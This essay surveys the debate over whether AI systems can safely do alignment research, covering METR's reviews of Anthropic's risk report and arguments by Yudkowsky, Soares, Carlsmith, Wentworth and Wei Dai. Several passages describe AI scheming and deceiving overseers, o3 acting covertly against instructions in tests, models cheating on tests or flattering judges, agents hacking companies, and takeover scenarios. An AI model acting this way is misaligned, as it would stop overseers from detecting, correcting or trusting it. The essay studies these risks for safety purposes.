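In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples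 that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither. For a later review of the risks from automated research, the company gave METR much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The models' limited ability reassured METR in October, but Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase that ability.

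## How far the pessimists accept AI help

METR's reassurance rested mostly on what Anthropic's models could not yet do. This does not reassure Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they think a model too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to solve alignment. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI able to solve alignment "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy".

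Other people who fear superintelligence would still give AI some of the work. How much depends on which of several arguments they accept and how much time they think humanity has.

### Who would let AI do what

Yudkowsky and Soares would use AI least. They expect that an AI of human ability could not solve alignment, and that an honest one would admit it. They think the work would take an AI more capable than the best human scientists, which people should neither build nor trust until they have solved alignment some other way. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the book's website, they remark that the idea of having AI solve alignment outlasted OpenAI's Superalignment team and that Anthropic now seems to treat it as central.

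Yudkowsky still held this view in August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, would use AI as a tool and little more. In 2022 he likened using one powerful AI to control another to releasing Godzilla to fight a bigger monster. The next year he argued that handing alignment research to an AI fails for the same reason that outsourcing often fails. A customer who doesn't understand a job can't tell whether the contractor has done it. A program that searches the literature or checks a calculation avoids this problem because the researcher still decides what the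 result means. Wentworth did not object to such tools, but he doubted they would speed up the hardest thinking by much.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would come up with theories to explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories, giving each answer as a probability. The system would help people with research, including research on how to build safer AI, and it could also serve as a safeguard against AIs that do act.

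An AI used as a guard would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the chance is too high. The limit must account for how often agents act. If the limit is a 0.01% chance of disaster and agents take 10,000 actions a day that each fall just under it, the chance of at least one disaster in a day is about 63%.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about a similar idea in a long online conversation. Ngo thought that training a system mainly to predict the world might make it much better than people at understanding things but much less inclined to pursue goals. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". An answer that people act on changes events, so a powerful and misaligned mind could do harm just by answering.

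Yudkowsky and Soares have also criticised Elon Musk's hope for a "truth-seeking" AI, arguing that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would have better uses for resources than keeping humans happy. That objection applies to an AI that wants truth, whereas Bengio's design is meant to have no wants. It is still unclear whether a system could plan original research without anything like a goal. The history of language models doesn't settle whether a predictor would develop goals by itself, because companies have deliberately turned these models into agents.

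The forecasters at the AI Futures Project rely on AI more heavily, if people slow down. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain returns to models that reason in English that people can read, brings in outside researchers, and uses each model to help align the next. The forecasters don't recommend that ending as a plan. They consider its technical assumptions optimistic, and in the story the company rushes through the work in months.

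Carlsmith's position is close to theirs. He says people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work, but calls it "extremely dangerous" to frantically attempt a great deal of it while AI is rapidly improving itself. He wants companies or governments to hold capabilities back.

### How MIRI came to seek a halt

MIRI once hoped for more from AI than it does now. Its plan for a limited-task AI and a pivotal act required someone to align a very capable system, and from 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research toward that goal. In December 2020 Soares reported that this effort had largely failed. A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone.

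On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke", but it opened with "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem".

ChatGPT then made people take powerful AI seriously, and the public and politicians responded to warnings of extinction more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

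MIRI's 2024 strategy therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless hands. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. It thought policy was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One staff member argued in a footnote that MIRI had more to offer through research.

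By 2025 MIRI had made the same case to a wider audience. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but claim that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent it.

MIRI does not want the halt to last for ever, and said in its 2024 strategy that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They would use the halt to make people smarter, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and let the smarter people work out alignment. Soares also thought regulators would find it much easier to tell whether an effort to enhance human intelligence had worked than whether an AI project had become safe enough to continue.

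AI could have a small role in this. Arbital's example of a pivotal act also ended with copies of researchers working on alignment, but in that example a task AGI designed the brain scanner. After a halt, people would have to develop the scanner themselves or with much weaker AI. One opponent of automated alignment might accept narrow AIs for research on human enhancement, if a treaty could define them without large loopholes.

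Smarter people might not solve the problem either. The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, pointed out that most of today's geniuses don't work on alignment and have probably done more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe. He expected extra geniuses to advance both dangerous AI and safety research, leading to the same outcome sooner. Others worry that a copied person who became vastly more powerful than everyone else could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith sees the appeal of enhanced humans, because they would probably start out with human values. But he thinks the technology would take so long to develop that it would require a long pause, which nobody should count on.

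### An AI clever enough to help

The first argument against automated alignment is that the work would require an AI to think about dangerous subjects. When Ngo suggested that an AI could contribute decisively by making progress on alignment faster than humans, Yudkowsky answered that this was more dangerous than having it design tiny machines. An AI can do engineering while knowing almost nothing about people, but to do alignment research it has to write AI code and understand in detail how its makers think, which are the abilities it would need to deceive them or build an unauthorised successor. He expected that in the first workable design, 98% of the effort would go into keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need.

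He also doubted that developers could separate the useful skill from the dangerous one. As an analogy, he described a system that is very good at driving red cars. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not make it unable to, because both take the same skill. In his view, the patterns of thought behind first-rate science would likewise be useful for manipulating people.

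Ngo replied that evolution had hardly shaped human brains for science but had shaped them a good deal for winning power over other people. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought that anyone who didn't understand what the two skills have in common would overestimate how far they could improve an AI's science without also making it good at taking over the world.

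Yudkowsky allowed one exception. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. People might then save the world with a fairly shallow system that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns and could search very widely. He thought "help us solve alignment" was nothing like this task. AI systems can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but most of these systems are general models that also write code and hold conversations. This fits his view that such skills develop together. It also shows that developers can use a model with these skills for a great deal of work before any takeover.

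Carlsmith answers the first argument by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and then use its help to build the superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would be able to do alignment research, so building the research AI can't be harder than building the superintelligence. If people can succeed alone, they can also succeed with help, and they might need that help to succeed.

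Yudkowsky and Soares believe that neither route is open to people as they are now, a possibility the comparison leaves out. They disagree with Carlsmith about how much easier the research AI would be to align. Carlsmith thinks it would be much easier. Like Leike, he doubts that such an AI would need long-term goals, and an AI without them has no reason to scheme. He adds that the training data of today's leading models already covers psychology, computer security and alignment itself, so asking the models to work on these subjects adds little danger.

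The evidence on scheming gives some support to both sides. In 2025 tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the model o3 sometimes acted covertly against its instructions, and further training made this rarer but did not end it. Some people take this as a warning that AIs scheme by nature. Others stress that the behaviour was rare, and that models that scheme only occasionally can usually catch one another.

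In 2022 Paul Christiano predicted that AI would help with alignment, by suggesting ideas and finding faults in them, well before it became catastrophically dangerous. The August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents outdid experienced researchers on known faults fits his prediction. But OpenAI's agents hacked other companies that same summer (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026), so AI became able to do real harm at about the same time as it became able to help.

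The stage in which AI can help but can't yet take over may be short. Bensinger and colleagues point out that Go programs spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals. Suppose a model becomes really useful for alignment when it can do tasks that take a person a month, and able to take over when it can do tasks that take a person eight months. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, the stage lasts a year. If models can take over once they can do two-month tasks, it lasts four months. A company that stopped making its models more capable at the start of this stage would have as long as it was willing to wait.

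### Telling good work from bad

The second argument is that people would not recognise a correct solution. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people who work on alignment directly usually conclude that they need to understand intelligence far better, and that science has made little progress on this in seventy years. An AI that made such progress would be explaining ideas its readers could not understand. If developers reject every proposal with a flaw they can see and keep asking for more, they will end up with one whose flaws they can't see.

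As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the ten years that people who care about AI risk spent arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Nobody could settle it, even though both were human and, in his view, honest. With automated researchers, he said, "you're going to have aliens talking to you about alignment", and the aliens might be lying.

Companies are often bad at recognising expertise even when it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the rule that passwords must contain capitals, digits and symbols. The man who wrote the US guidelines behind that rule apologised for it in 2017, because long and memorable phrases are harder for machines to guess, but banks were still enforcing it in 2025.

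Wentworth reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI lies. In 2025 he argued that the most likely disaster is that early automated researchers produce a plausible but wrong solution, nobody notices the error, and the company uses the solution to build a superintelligence. Researchers at the AI Security Institute later stated the same worry precisely in their argument about hard-to-supervise tasks.

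In his reply, Carlsmith first separates judging a piece of work from judging whoever produced it. A detective believes a long, consistent alibi partly because the story holds together and partly because few people could invent so much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove nothing. When developers can't fully judge a piece of research, they can still study the AI that wrote it. For example, they can train a model on physics problems that they can mark, then test whether it stays honest on somewhat harder ones that they can also mark. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on even harder problems. They can also look for signs of deception in its internal activity.

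Testing how a model behaves on checkable problems answers Wentworth's worry better than Yudkowsky's. It can expose a model that is careless or too eager to please, but not one that behaves well on exactly those problems because it knows people are checking them. Carlsmith agrees that the method fails against such a schemer unless developers find some other way to detect it. The long dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is also mostly about conceptual questions, which Carlsmith would leave until automated experiments had improved people's judgement. He concedes that if people can't agree on which human research is good, it is unclear whose standard an AI would have to meet.

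Spotting a problem is also different from fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which a young AI openly says that it will betray its makers once it is more capable. The staff blame alarmist articles in its training data and repeatedly train it to stop saying this, which teaches it to deceive them. Carlsmith agrees that the danger is real but thinks it is smaller if developers separate training from testing, as Leike proposed, and don't train a model directly against the warning sign.

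### Right the first time

Somebody eventually has to switch on a system that could take over, however good the assistants are. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humanity would probably die because it could not get certain dangerous things right on the first try, at a level where one mistake kills everyone.

In 2023 Yudkowsky asked Jan Leike how the Superalignment team would know if it was failing. Leike answered that the team would measure progress on each part of its research, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology was developing. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reports the exchange, thought it would be fatal to treat GPT-5 as a measure of progress on superintelligence. Some methods may work only while a model is clever enough to follow them but not to get around them, and others may fail on weak models but work on strong ones.

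Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people have to get alignment right the first time an AI could really take over with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Engineers have to get a bridge right before traffic crosses it, and they have learned how from smaller bridges and from tests on steel.

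Carlsmith makes the related point that evidence from safe situations can justify predictions about dangerous ones. For example, people who know a man called Bob well can be confident that he won't stab them if they hand him a butcher's knife, although nobody has tested this. Carlsmith also suggests that people could confine a superintelligence and study its internals without asking it to do anything, which he thinks would be much easier than confining one they also want to use.

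The example of Bob works because people have seen many humans with knives, but no one has seen an AI with the chance to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a new situation does change behaviour. Early humans seemed to care about healthy food because the foods they liked were mostly good for them. When their descendants invented Oreos, they showed that the underlying taste was for sugar and fat. An AI's good behaviour might likewise depend on the limits of its present situation, and the AI could invent ways past those limits.

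Each new ability might also bring new ways to fail. One critic of step-by-step alignment compared it to computer security, where programmers have spent decades fixing holes without eliminating them, because they keep adding features that can open new ones. Carlsmith accepts that new abilities create new problems, but answers that developers could study them in the new system itself, as long as it can't take over at once. The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly AI will gain the power to take over, which Soares and Christiano argued about in 2022.

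### The assistant also works for the race

The fourth argument, which Mowshowitz also made against OpenAI's plan, is that the assistants would speed up not only alignment research but also the race to more capable AI.

Suppose that aligning a dangerous system needs ten years of research at today's pace, and that building one needs two. Without AI help, people would have to delay building it by eight years to have alignment ready in time. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes one year and building the dangerous system takes about ten weeks. Alignment still takes longer, but the necessary delay shrinks from eight years to less than ten months.

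This is close to Carlsmith's reason for wanting automated alignment research despite his worries about the race. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to hold back for very long, so he values anything that reduces how long they need to. By the same reasoning, the plan depends heavily on some pause, because without one, a tenfold speedup of everything leaves alignment proportionally just as far behind.

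Carlsmith's second reply is that the problems that make alignment research hard to automate, such as models that cheat on tests or flatter the people who judge them, also make capabilities research hard to automate. They will slow the race down, and companies will spend heavily on solving them. He sees two limits to this reassurance. A company whose training run fails because an AI cheated can start again, but cheating in the case for a model's safety might leave no chance to try again. Companies might also solve the general problem only after most of the rapid progress has happened.

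People who expect companies to give alignment too few resources, as OpenAI reportedly did with Leike's team, have reason to oppose the plan even if they agree with Leike on every technical question.

### Problems that nobody can see

Wei Dai's objection would apply even to honest and skilful AI researchers at a well-meaning company. He distinguishes safety problems by whether the people in charge can understand them. If a model deletes files and lies about it, any executive or official can see the problem and will hesitate to release the model. He calls other problems illegible because few people understand them or nobody has noticed them yet, so they give no one a reason to delay the release.

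His example is MIRI's old plan for a Friendly AI, which relied on new and disputed answers in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. A mistake there could have spoiled the future without producing any error that a programmer would see.

Automated researchers could make this worse. Suppose a company will launch once it has solved every safety problem it knows about, and it knows about 15 of the 20 that exist. If its staff need six years to solve the 15, outside critics have six years to discover some of the other five. If AI solves the 15 in six months, the company launches with the other five unsolved, and anyone looking for them has had much less time.

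An AI could also look for the hidden problems, but Wei Dai doubts it would be good at it. He thinks humans are far worse at philosophy than at inventing technology, and that AIs may be just as lopsided or more so. More recently he has said the same of strategy. He asks why, if MIRI's plan was bad, so few people whose job was to think about humanity's future argued against it. He would like AIs to be better at strategy than at invention so that they could warn people about such mistakes, but he admits that an AI gifted at strategy is itself dangerous. He still thinks, as he did years ago, that people should try to slow or pause AI while they work this out.

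Carlsmith doubts that safe superintelligence needs so much philosophy. People learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through experiments and mathematics, and they needed very little research that these methods couldn't check. He thinks an aligned AI must be able to do ethics as well as people can, but that people may not need to make much progress in ethics first, just as they don't need new physics to automate physics.

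That answer is persuasive for problems that show up in tests, as when a badly designed rocket explodes. But an AI that acted on a mistaken theory of what is good might run smoothly for centuries. Byrnes replies that Wei Dai's complaint counts against every project that might build superintelligence, including a large international one, since all of them would have illegible problems. He thinks the complaint could favor one plan over another only if the alternative were that nobody built superintelligence at all, and he doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence for ever.

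### What more time would change

These people disagree less than their language suggests about whether superintelligence can be aligned. Yudkowsky doesn't think it's impossible. He told Ngo that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain methods simple and reliable enough to build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He thinks humanity is trying to align superintelligence without those methods.

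More time would reduce some of the disagreement. Carlsmith says that if people could hold AI back indefinitely, they should probably go as far as possible with human labour, which they trust most. He still suspects that they should build an automated alignment researcher next rather than go straight for superintelligence, because it is easier to build and very useful. A long pause would change how much he relies on AI at each stage, but it might not change what he would build next. It would also greatly weaken the race argument and allow more time for Wei Dai's hidden problems to become apparent.

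Yudkowsky and Soares value a pause mainly because people could become more capable during it. They don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment just by having more time, with or without help from a human-level AI. They disagree with more optimistic researchers about how hard the problem is, and a pause of any length wouldn't settle that disagreement.

It also explains why they sound so much surer than their opponents. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* agrees that an AI takeover is plausible, but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98% likely. To people without a strong theory, it looks as if a human-level AI might or might not scheme. One defender of Yudkowsky's book answered by asking for the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. The last digit must be 0, because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hadn't noticed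 this might think any digit was possible. On this account, Yudkowsky has noticed something similar about AI. His critics reply that nobody has given an argument about AI that is nearly as short or as certain.

Carlsmith thinks many opponents of automated alignment research accept that AI will do some of the work, as Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to. They object to handing the work to an AI that isn't aligned well enough, and they believe people would first have to solve more of the problem themselves than the companies intend to.
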